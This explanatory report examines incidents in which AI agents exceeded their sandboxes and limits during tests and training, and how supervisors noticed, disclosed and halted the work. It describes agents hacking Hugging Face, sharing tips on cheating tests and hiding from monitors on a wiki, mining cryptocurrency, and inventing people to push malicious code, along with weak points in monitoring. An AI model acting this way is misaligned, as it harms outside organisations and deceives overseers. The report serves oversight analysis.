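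Several senior managers would review the safety case for each training run, and any of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group cannot veto runs. The managers in charge of a run would be responsible for its safety case, which would count in their performance reviews. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time. By late October, OpenAI said it was using safety cases to decide whether training and evaluation could go ahead.

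A written safety case is useful because a later investigator can compare it with what happened. But the team that writes it wants the run to continue, and the proposed reviewers are all executives of the same company. OpenAI also acknowledges that AI safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complications.

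### How biosafety levels compare

Biologists who work with dangerous microbes use four standard biosafety levels, so they don't have to design containment from scratch. Level 1 is for microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill. Level 4 is for often deadly ones such as Ebola, which workers handle in sealed cabinets or while wearing suits with their own air supply. A US government manual describes the practices, equipment and building features for each level. The manual is guidance, but federal inspectors visit laboratories registered to hold the most dangerous pathogens. Inspectors can measure whether air flows into the room, so they don't have to rely on the judgment of researchers who want to do the experiment.

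AI has no equivalent of biosafety levels. CNN's report on the July incident pointed out that no such rules exist to keep AI agents from escaping. RAND's security levels are also numbered and written by outsiders, but they describe protection against thieves, while a biosafety level is based on the danger of what is inside. A comparable scale for agents would base the required isolation on what the agent can do, with the strictest level for models that can break out of well-defended systems.

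Such a scale would be especially useful to universities, where a PI now has to judge the isolation personally or trust a student to do so. With the scale, the PI could ask whether the cluster had passed inspection for a certain kind of agent and, if it hadn't, take the project to one that had.

A scale of isolation levels for AI would be harder to write than the one for biology. Microbiologists usually know which organism they are handling, but AI developers may discover what a model can do only after training it. A model may also look for faults in its isolation, which a virus doesn't do, and engineers change the software around the model every week. An annual inspection would therefore miss a great deal, and inspectors would need to test the isolation against a current model as well as check it against a list.

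## What happened when AI systems went beyond their limits under supervision?

By the end of September 2026, the public knew of at least eight cases in which AI agents had gone beyond the limits set by a developer or tester. Several happened during cyber tests, where an agent tries to break into a practice network, so they resemble what could go wrong with the flaw-finding agent. Companies supervised most of the work, and a government institute supervised some. None of the eight came from a university.

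### Alibaba's ROME agent

The earliest case involved ROME, an agent that the Chinese technology company Alibaba trained to write software and do other long tasks. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduced ROME, describes a training system that runs the agent's work in secure sandboxes. ROME nevertheless used some of the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency, which nobody had asked it to do.

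The researchers learned of the episode when the cloud firewall raised alerts. The firewall was there to catch ordinary intruders and misconfigured machines, and the team hadn't built it to supervise the agent. Outsiders know about the episode because the team chose to report it in its December 2025 paper.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. The agents were supposed to work in sealed sandboxes, without access to the internet or one another. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks to measure the models' full ability. Most of the problems came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and never intended to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

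Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: two from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. The investigators warn that they had to rely on AI agents, which are often unreliable, for much of the analysis.

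Those 1,200 agents were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, and most of them had a task that turned out to be impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other.

The same report gives the dates on which OpenAI's staff noticed something.

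| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent exchanging messages with others, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; responders trace it to an ExploitGym test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of a shared internal service, and take it offline |
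| 7 July | Cyber tests resume after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the incident affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A security tool at OpenAI raises an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems |
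| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and starts containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face about a break-in that OpenAI's own agents had carried out. It made the connection three days later, partly by luck, while investigating a separate alert from 19 July about agents attacking OpenAI's systems. Responders found Hugging Face passwords and keys among those agents' files, and Hugging Face recognised some of them from its own investigation.

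OpenAI identified its own role nine days after the break-in began and told the public a day later, which was quick. But by then 23 days had passed since the alert of 27 June, when responders already knew that agents in this test were passing messages and using a shared service in ways they shouldn't. OpenAI's report acknowledges that the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not grasp the significance of those messages at the time, and that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company "missed and failed to act on" several warnings.

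All these dates come from OpenAI, which hired the security company CrowdStrike to help check its findings. OpenAI also chose the dates that the outside investigators examined. Their review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs, and they did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Their findings are therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but not of how well the supervisors performed.

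### The German wiki and the Medicare portal

Another group of OpenAI's agents was allowed to read the internet but not write to it, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026). In May 2026, these agents began posting on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents made more than 15,000 edits over roughly two months, many of them tips on cheating in their tests and hiding from human monitors.

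The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, and one agent responded by posting directions to a backup page. The moderators may well have been the first people to notice the activity, but OpenAI has not said when it found out. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the activity stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers who studied the edits took this as a sign that staff had discovered the agents and shut them down.

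According to Reuters, those researchers came from outside OpenAI and found the edits in late August while searching the web for signs of unauthorised agents. The story came out on 4 September. Unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which is narrower than the allegation. It acknowledged the episode on 5 September (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026).

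OpenAI argued that the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face and so did not belong in a report on that incident. This is partly fair, but the report does describe an episode from May in which agents used Hugging Face's site without permission during what OpenAI calls unrelated work. In any case, OpenAI could have published an account of the wiki episode separately. It also had a direct opportunity to mention the episode when two members of Congress, Greg Casar and Pat Ryan, wrote to the company after the Hugging Face attack. Ryan says they asked whether OpenAI knew of similar cases and got no answer. Casar (2026) called the company's reply of 31 August "insufficient" in a letter dated two days before the wiki story appeared.

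Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reported on 9 September that independent researchers had found at least a dozen sites besides the wiki where agents, seemingly OpenAI's, had posted messages or taken other unauthorised actions.

OpenAI's agents had also gone beyond their limits on 18 June at the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days later and six days after the wiki story. This delay is serious even if nothing was damaged, because the operator of a public service can't check for damage from an incident it doesn't know about.

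### One contractor and several developers

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all cyber tests the same day. By the next day it had found six runs in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest run dated from April.

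The tests took place in an environment belonging to Irregular, a security company that tests models for several developers. Claude was supposed to break into fictional targets inside a simulation, and it was told it had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, it did have access, and neither company knew. In the worst case, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data. In another, harmful code written by Claude Mythos 5 ran on 15 real computers.

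Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. It reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Without Anthropic's review, quite possibly nobody would ever have found out. Anthropic found the problem within a day of starting to look, which suggests it could have found it in April.

On 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic, Irregular told OpenAI that one of OpenAI's models had done much the same thing. OpenAI (2026) announced this on 4 August. Its model had attacked a real website because the site's name happened to match that of a fictional company in the test. Models from Meta and Google were also involved in incidents in Irregular's tests.

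When developers share a contractor, one faulty test environment can affect every developer that relies on it. But the shared contractor also meant that news of the fault could spread quickly. Hugging Face's announcement helped OpenAI find its role in the July attack, OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's review, and Anthropic's warning to Irregular apparently led OpenAI to learn of another case of its own. If any of these companies had not shared what it knew, the others might have taken much longer to learn what had happened.

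### An incident at a government institute

The UK's AISI, a public body that tests companies' models and has no product to launch, also had an incident. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cyber test in which agents using seven models were allowed to attack a simulated network. AISI deliberately gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it had the developers' cyber safeguards switched off.

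In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions that affected, or could have affected, real people and organisations. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them, both in a single run. Mythos 5 took the other 17, in nine of the 43 runs it took part in, or about one in five, although much of the activity came from one agent that kept going.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases avoiding harm depended on an alert human.

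The behaviour began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems. The team running the test started reading the agent's records within minutes, and AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within about an hour. It told OpenAI on 3 August and published its report by the next day.

AISI handled the discovery well, but the agents had already been active for three days. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had no system for watching this kind of test as it ran. AISI says it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as the models improved.

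### How often did the project's own supervisors notice first?

The table adds the breach during an OpenAI training run in September that came up in the discussion of monitoring.

| Case | Who supervised | Limit | Who noticed first | Time before the supervisor knew | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's ROME | Alibaba's researchers | Stay within the training sandbox | Alibaba's cloud firewall | Unclear | Paper in December 2025 |
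| OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI | No internet, no contact between agents | Hugging Face, though OpenAI had seen earlier signs | 9 days from the start of the break-in | Public a day later |
| OpenAI and the German wiki | OpenAI | Read the internet but don't write to it | Apparently the wiki's moderators | OpenAI has not said | OpenAI confirmed it over three months after it began |
| OpenAI and Medicare | OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Government told after 84 days |
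| Anthropic and three organisations | Anthropic and Irregular | Attack only simulated targets | Anthropic, reviewing old records | About three months for the earliest | Victims contacted 3 days after discovery, public after 6 |
| OpenAI, Meta and Google models at Irregular | Irregular and the developers | Attack only simulated targets | Irregular, in OpenAI's case | Unclear | OpenAI told the public 6 days after hearing |
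| AISI's cyber test | AISI | Attack only a simulated network | AISI's security team | 3 days | Public within about a week |
| OpenAI's September training run | OpenAI | No unapproved outside connections | OpenAI's monitors | 15 minutes | The same month |

If anyone at the institution or contractor responsible for the work counts as a supervisor, supervisors noticed first in five of the seven cases where the first observer is reasonably clear. That record sounds fairly good for internal supervision. The exceptions are Hugging Face and the wiki.

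The result is much worse if the count includes only breaches that the people running the project, or monitors built to watch it, caught as they happened. Only one of the seven cases, the September training run, qualifies. Alibaba's warning came from a firewall. At AISI, the security team alerted the testers. Anthropic found its incidents long after the runs had ended, and Irregular apparently went back to its own tests only after Anthropic's warning.

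One could reasonably classify a few of these cases differently. OpenAI's staff saw agents breaking rules in May and June, so one might credit OpenAI with noticing the Hugging Face agents before Hugging Face did. If anything, that would make the record of supervision look worse, because the staff who noticed let the tests go on.

General security tools did better than one might expect. They raised the alarm at Alibaba, at AISI and, on 27 June and 19 July, at OpenAI. These tools check for unusual traffic and stolen passwords, and an agent that escapes tends to generate such traffic and use such passwords. They are much less likely to catch an agent that quietly edits a public wiki.

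### Were these just configuration errors?

Anthropic considers its three incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). Claude had been told to break into a target and mistook the real systems it found for part of the exercise. It used basic methods and never tried to escape. On this view, the remedy is mostly better test preparation, such as checking the network before each test and explaining clearly what is off limits. Anthropic also points out that its newest model, an internal research version, concluded on its own that its target was real and stopped.

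This view has some merit in the other cases too. OpenAI gave its agents tasks that nobody could solve. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, didn't tell them how they could use it, and in some runs misworded the task so that it seemed impossible to solve within the rules. OpenAI later found that agents could be over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task when it ran them with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get.

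The models' own records don't always fit the explanation that faulty wording was to blame. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that it was dealing with a real company, and it continued each time. Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then convinced itself that the internet was fake. AISI reports that some agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so faulty wording can't be the full explanation. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents joined the attack on Hugging Face after recognising that it was outside their assigned task.

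According to the security news site CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Its technical report describes how training had made the problem worse. Agents sometimes earned rewards after exploring systems they should not have touched, and they did so increasingly often during one training run.

The two explanations probably fit different cases. The breaches at Irregular would not have happened if someone had checked the connection, whereas the Hugging Face agents worked hard to get past controls that did exist. This distinction matters less for judging supervision than the companies' discussions of it suggest. Checking the configuration is the supervisor's job, so calling a breach "only a configuration error" defends the model but not the people in charge of it. The distinction does affect how much the repairs need to cover, because a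 checklist can prevent a connection from being left open by mistake but won't be enough for an agent that looks for a way around the controls.

### What the institutions changed

The previous section described most of the technical fixes, such as cutting training off from the live internet and blocking traffic by default. Procedural changes are at least as important, because several failures involved people who had some of the facts and didn't act on them.

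OpenAI is rewriting its plan for responding to incidents. The new plan will specify which kinds of misbehaviour staff must report upwards and how urgently. It will also name who can pause the work, who tells outsiders affected by an incident and who approves a restart. The on-call staff who let the ExploitGym run continue in June apparently had no such rule to go by. OpenAI is also building a way to stop every copy of a given test across the company at once. During the response to the July attack, it believed it had shut down a whole family of research models by 23 July and then found another version still running, which it shut down on 29 July. (It also paused some training, a decision that the next section covers.)

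Anthropic promised to monitor the records of its tests continuously, improve its tools for investigating them and check its contractors more rigorously. AISI no longer allows internet access by default and requires testers to justify it each time. It is adding checks that each task can be solved in the intended way, and monitors that can block an action during a test. It has also started reviewing its past tests for anything it missed, as Anthropic did.

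OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on the scope of tests that outsiders run on its models, when it allows internet access or weaker safeguards, when a test must stop and who must be told about an incident. Irregular paused the affected tests, added safeguards and began writing guidance for other testers.

The September breach is the best evidence that some of this has worked, since OpenAI noticed it in minutes rather than days. The boundary still failed, so the improvement was in detection and response.

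Disclosure has changed the least. After the wiki story, OpenAI said the industry had no standard for reporting such incidents and promised to publish its own framework within weeks. OpenAI was right that there was no standard, but Anthropic and AISI both published full accounts without one, within about a week of discovery.

### How representative are the known cases?

Nobody can calculate from these cases how often containment fails. When a sandbox works, there is usually nothing to publish, and outsiders can't distinguish an institution that has had no breaches from one that hasn't looked for them. This applies especially to universities, which probably do little live monitoring, so the lack of university cases is weak evidence that their agents have stayed within their limits.

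Two of the institutions published the number of runs they examined. Anthropic found break-ins at real organisations in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, and AISI found unsanctioned actions of any kind in ten of 122, or about one in 12. The rates differ so much partly because they measure different things. Anthropic's runs came from a huge range of tests, most of which presumably had no open internet connection, while AISI's came from a single difficult test with the internet deliberately switched on. Neither rate is much help in predicting what would happen in an ordinary lab.

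The eight cases in the table are also less independent than they look. Four involve OpenAI alone, two involve Irregular, and Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each appear in more than one. Nearly all the cases became public in the same three months, after one attack prompted people to look for them.

Several institutions had intentionally removed the usual safeguards. This is a legitimate way to find out what a model can do, so the same models might behave much better when customers use them. That is less reassuring to supervisors, because high-risk projects have to go through this kind of testing, and the model is least restricted when its supervisors know the least about it.

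Selective disclosure makes the true number of incidents impossible to know, but it's clearly larger than eight. METR has documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Not all of these would count as containment failures. In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal (2026) quotes an employee who told Time magazine that the affair felt like "a big warning shot" from outside and also mentioned "related incidents" inside the company. The wiki incident would probably still be missing from the list if a few volunteers had not searched through old websites in August.

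Future cases may also be harder to reconstruct. Investigators worked out much of what happened in the Hugging Face attack from the agents' written reasoning, where the agents often wrote openly about cheating. OpenAI found in its own tests that Astra's reasoning reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour.

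## Why do internal supervisors miss or tolerate danger, and when have they stopped a project?

OpenAI's staff saw agents breaking their limits more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and they let the tests continue. Careful, honest people can make that kind of mistake. The developer may suffer only a small part of the harm if things go wrong, its checks may all miss the same problems, and its staff may have far too much to read or fear losing their jobs if they object. But companies have stopped training runs and held back finished models, sometimes at real expense.

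### A risk worth taking, for the developer

Suppose a company is deciding whether to finish the flaw-finding agent. (The figures are imaginary.) Finishing it would earn the company B = $1 billion, but the agent would have a probability p = 1% of causing a disaster. A disaster would cost the company $20 billion in lawsuits and lost business, and would cost everyone, including the company, $500 billion in total.

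The company compares its gain with its own expected loss:

p × own loss = 1% × $20 billion = $0.2 billion

That is a fifth of the gain, so the company goes ahead. For society, the expected loss is much larger:

p × total loss = 1% × $500 billion = $5 billion

The agent is a bad bet for society unless its total benefits exceed $5 billion. They might, because customers benefit as well as the company, but the company's decision doesn't depend on whether they do.

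On these figures, the company would stop only if p were above 5%. If its profit were the only benefit, society would want it to stop if p were above 0.2%. If p is between those two numbers, an honest supervisor with the right figures can approve a project that is bad for everyone else. Better testing won't help, because the supervisor already knows the danger. For a 1% risk to deter the company, its own loss would have to exceed $100 billion, and most companies aren't worth that much.

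A university lab has less at stake than a company, but its incentives are skewed in the same way. It gains a paper and perhaps its next grant, but it could not come close to paying for the damage if its AI agent shut down a hospital.

In practice, nobody knows p. One reasonable person might estimate it at 0.1% and another at 5%, and an executive with a launch date to meet has a reason to prefer the lower estimate.

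The sum also leaves out conscience. Executives live in the same world as everyone else, and many say they are worried about it. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes a post by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, who write that they would rather never build superintelligence (AI far beyond human abilities) than give up human control of the future. They also acknowledge that OpenAI's pause in September hurt it competitively, and they want common standards so that developers who put safety first don't lose out. They may well mean all of it, but their call for standards suggests they don't expect conscience to be enough.

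There is some evidence that OpenAI has put its release schedule ahead of safety. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that 20 House Democrats sent to Altman on 29 October. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. This account is third-hand, but if it is right, the executives had the information they needed and weighed it against a launch date.

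ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports a broader accusation, made in a lawsuit against OpenAI. California's attorney general alleges 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. No court has yet tested these claims.

### Checks that fail together

Companies often answer such worries by pointing to several layers of checks. Suppose there are three, and each misses 10% of dangers. If their mistakes are independent, the share of dangers that gets past all three is tiny:

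0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose that a fifth of each check's misses have a cause common to all three. A fifth of 10% is 2%, and those dangers get past every check. Each check also misses another 8% for reasons of its own, so the total is roughly:

0.02 + (0.08 × 0.08 × 0.08) = 0.02 + 0.0005 = 0.0205, or about 2%

The three checks now miss about 20 of 1,000 dangers instead of one. Adding a fourth check of the same kind barely helps, because it would also miss the 2% that the other three all miss for a common cause. Halving that 2% would help far more.

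A shared assumption can be a common cause of failure. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced RL training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It monitored some, but not all, other runs in which a model could use tools. The cyber test that went wrong was an evaluation, so it may well have been unmonitored. A review of the monitors' quality could have found no fault, since the mistake was about where to use them.

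People also tend to see the kind of problem they are trained to see. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, OpenAI handled it as a security incident. The security team's repair happened to wipe the message board the agents had been using, and apparently nobody asked what it meant that the agents had one.

Outsiders can help because they have different assumptions. METR and Redwood Research, the two organisations whose researchers investigated the attack, also ran a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems in 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said they had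 not verified this.

OpenAI's monitors, its own investigators and the outside reviewers all rely on the reasoning that models write out as they work, and this shared dependence may become a more worrying common cause of failure. Staff at some AI companies discussed new designs this summer that could reason for longer while writing down less, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal article. If a company adopted such a design, all of these checks would lose much of their evidence at once.

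In a university, the professor, the student and the paper's reviewers may all have trained in machine learning. If none of them knows much about network security, together they will catch few more security risks than one of them would alone.

### Seventy thousand messages

If a person spent 30 seconds on each of the 70,000 messages and files that the Hugging Face agents exchanged, the reading would take:

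70,000 × 30 seconds = 2,100,000 seconds, or about 583 hours

That is nearly 15 weeks of full-time work for one person. In thirty seconds, a person can read a short message but can't check whether it is true. The total also leaves out everything the agents did besides writing to each other.

Companies could slow their agents down until people can keep up, but this would remove much of the reason for using agents. According to secureainow's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, METR knew of no company that strictly required human oversight of its agents' actions, although the agents often had permissions similar to an employee's.

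So supervisors depend on automated monitoring, such as OpenAI's detectors and AI reviewers. People see what the software sends on to them.

The number of people available to review alerts limits how sensitive the monitoring software can be. A hundred copies of an agent could take six million actions in a week, at the pace assumed earlier for the professor's lab. If the monitor flags one action in 1,000, staff must review 6,000 alerts. At ten minutes each, that takes 1,000 hours, or 25 people working full-time for the week. If it flags one in 10,000, two or three people can review them all. Most managers would choose the second setting, and they might never find out which dangerous actions it failed to flag.

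Supervisors could check the monitor by reading a random sample of the actions that raised no alert. But if they read 500 and found nothing wrong, they could rule out only a rate of bad actions above about 0.6%, by a standard statistical rule of thumb. Among six million actions, there could still be about 36,000 bad ones. With this check, supervisors would notice a monitor that was failing badly but could easily overlook one that missed a few serious actions.

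Some dangers are also hard to detect when reviewers check each action separately. An agent might copy a file on Monday, open an account on Wednesday and send a message on Friday, with each step looking like ordinary work. The reviewers are AI models too, so they may share weaknesses with the model they are checking, and the same flaw could cause both a dangerous action and the failure to catch it.

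Automated monitoring is still much better than none. Without it, a professor would have to choose a few dozen of the six million actions to check and hope they included any dangerous ones.

### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Monitoring also depends on people willing to say that something is wrong. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three employees, whom the press identified as the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had led a well-known paper on keeping models' written reasoning readable. Korbak was also OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

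On 1 September, The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. The story seems to have prompted OpenAI to look for a leak. Hindustan Times reports that the company suspected the three employees of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the July attack, who then worked at Redwood. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with him to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI fired all three, in separate meetings that began at the same time.

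Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces OpenAI's statement explaining the firings. The company said it had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the breach of trust went beyond what they had described in public. It also said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman added that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal for this, but that Signal wasn't the only reason for the firings.

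The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. The researchers say nobody told them in writing what they had mishandled. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, though "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about a proposal to keep models' reasoning visible.

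Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem, which makes it harder to tell why the company fired her.

Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI dismissed three of its internal critics after an honest leak investigation or used the investigation as a pretext, because the two would look much the same. OpenAI was worried about a kind of information that Anthropic also protects. When Anthropic gave METR's staff access similar to an employee's, it told its own staff not to share model designs. Employers also have ordinary reasons to keep personnel matters private, but OpenAI is asking people to take its word about the dismissals.

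The effect of the firings on supervision depends less on who is right than on what the remaining staff believe. If they can't tell which conversation got their colleagues fired, it is safest to avoid outsiders altogether. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns, and Balesni, quoted by CNBC (2026), says they worry that the company will search their phones. Both have an interest in saying so. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi noted soon afterwards that current employees had not commented at all, which could mean that they were frightened or that they didn't know what had happened.

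OpenAI had tolerated a good deal of dissent until then. On 11 September, about three weeks before he lost his job, Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did but very happy that he was allowed to say so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*.

In an earlier dispute, OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Later that year another former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of very advanced AI. These accounts also come from people who left unhappily, though there are now several of them.

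In an open letter, the three researchers asked OpenAI to bring in outside safety evaluators as promised, keep its models' reasoning readable and protect open discussion with outside researchers. OpenAI said it agreed. The researchers also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations. The House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and set a deadline of 13 November for answers to their questions.

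The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to drop METR, but it has not. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, including METR. How useful these agreements are will depend partly on whether employees feel free to talk to the evaluators. Whistleblower laws may protect some of those who do, but employees who don't know what they are allowed to share will probably share much less than they are allowed to.

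### What companies have stopped

Supervisors inside companies have also stopped work, or persuaded somebody else to, several times in 2026.

| Decision | What prompted it | Before or after harm? | Has it ended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training, August | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might be dangerously good at cyberattacks | After the attack, but before any known harm from Astra | Yes. Two weeks for models meant for release; the largest run waited until 28 August |
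| OpenAI pauses training and tool use for its most capable models, September | A research model gained limited internet access | After a breach, but before any reported damage | Yes, after 11 days |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra, September | The model often ignored instructions in internal tests | Before | Not by 18 November |
| Anthropic stops cyber tests and pauses its riskier RL environments, July and August | The Hugging Face attack and a review of its own tests | After break-ins at three organisations | The RL pause lasted several weeks |
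| Meta delays a Muse model | Safety and security concerns, according to Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive | Apparently before | Unclear |

OpenAI's August pause came late, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face and four other services that Fortune (2026) says the company didn't name. As soon as it understood the attack, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety research first.

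The September pause is more encouraging, because OpenAI stopped most work on its best models after a fairly small breach. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a statement in which OpenAI acknowledged that, during the pause, the AI agents it uses to test its defences escaped from sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses the agents found before restarting. The pause was therefore useful, but OpenAI had been training its models with those weaknesses in place.

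OpenAI restarted on 1 October but didn't announce this until 23 October, and it's hard for outsiders to object to a restart they hear about three weeks later. On 29 October, the House Democrats were still asking the company to keep the pause until there was independent oversight.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company stopping before harm. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but decided that it was too unreliable. In November, OpenAI said that it holds back models like this one when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. However, a model that ignores instructions is also a bad product. Customers would have complained, and OpenAI itself stood to lose a lot, so it had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to hold the model back. It could also sell GPT-6.1 Sol instead, which it had launched on 29 September at a fifth of Astra's price.

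Holding back a model is harder when the problem is that it works too well. Anthropic did this in spring 2026, when it withheld its Mythos model because of the cybersecurity risks. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, accepts that people saw this as an attempt to be responsible, but objects that the public was relying on the discretion of a few executives. The next executive might decide differently. This is a fair objection to relying on such decisions, but not to withholding Mythos.

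Less is known about the remaining two cases. Anthropic's break-ins happened during cyber tests, so its decision to also pause its riskier RL environments looks partly like a precaution. Zuckerberg mentioned Meta's delay in September while suggesting that the industry didn't need to slow down. He used the delay as evidence that companies can supervise themselves, but it is weak evidence without more detail.

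Companies seem better at stopping a release than at stopping a test. In these examples, they delayed releases before anyone got hurt, but most of the pauses in training and testing followed a breach. Unlike a release, a test may have no date, no review and no customers who will be angry if it goes badly, and the people it harms are strangers. OpenAI's precautions with Astra in August are a partial exception, and they followed a formal finding about what the model could do.

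None of these decisions came from a university. Professors may also stop runs, but they would have no reason to announce it publicly.

### How far does inside knowledge go?

OpenAI can use its Control Room to stop a training run in under a minute, even at night. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that every request for output from a research model needs authorisation from Control Room. If Control Room itself breaks down, the models stop. An outside body could do the same only if it had deep access to the company's computers and kept its own staff on call.

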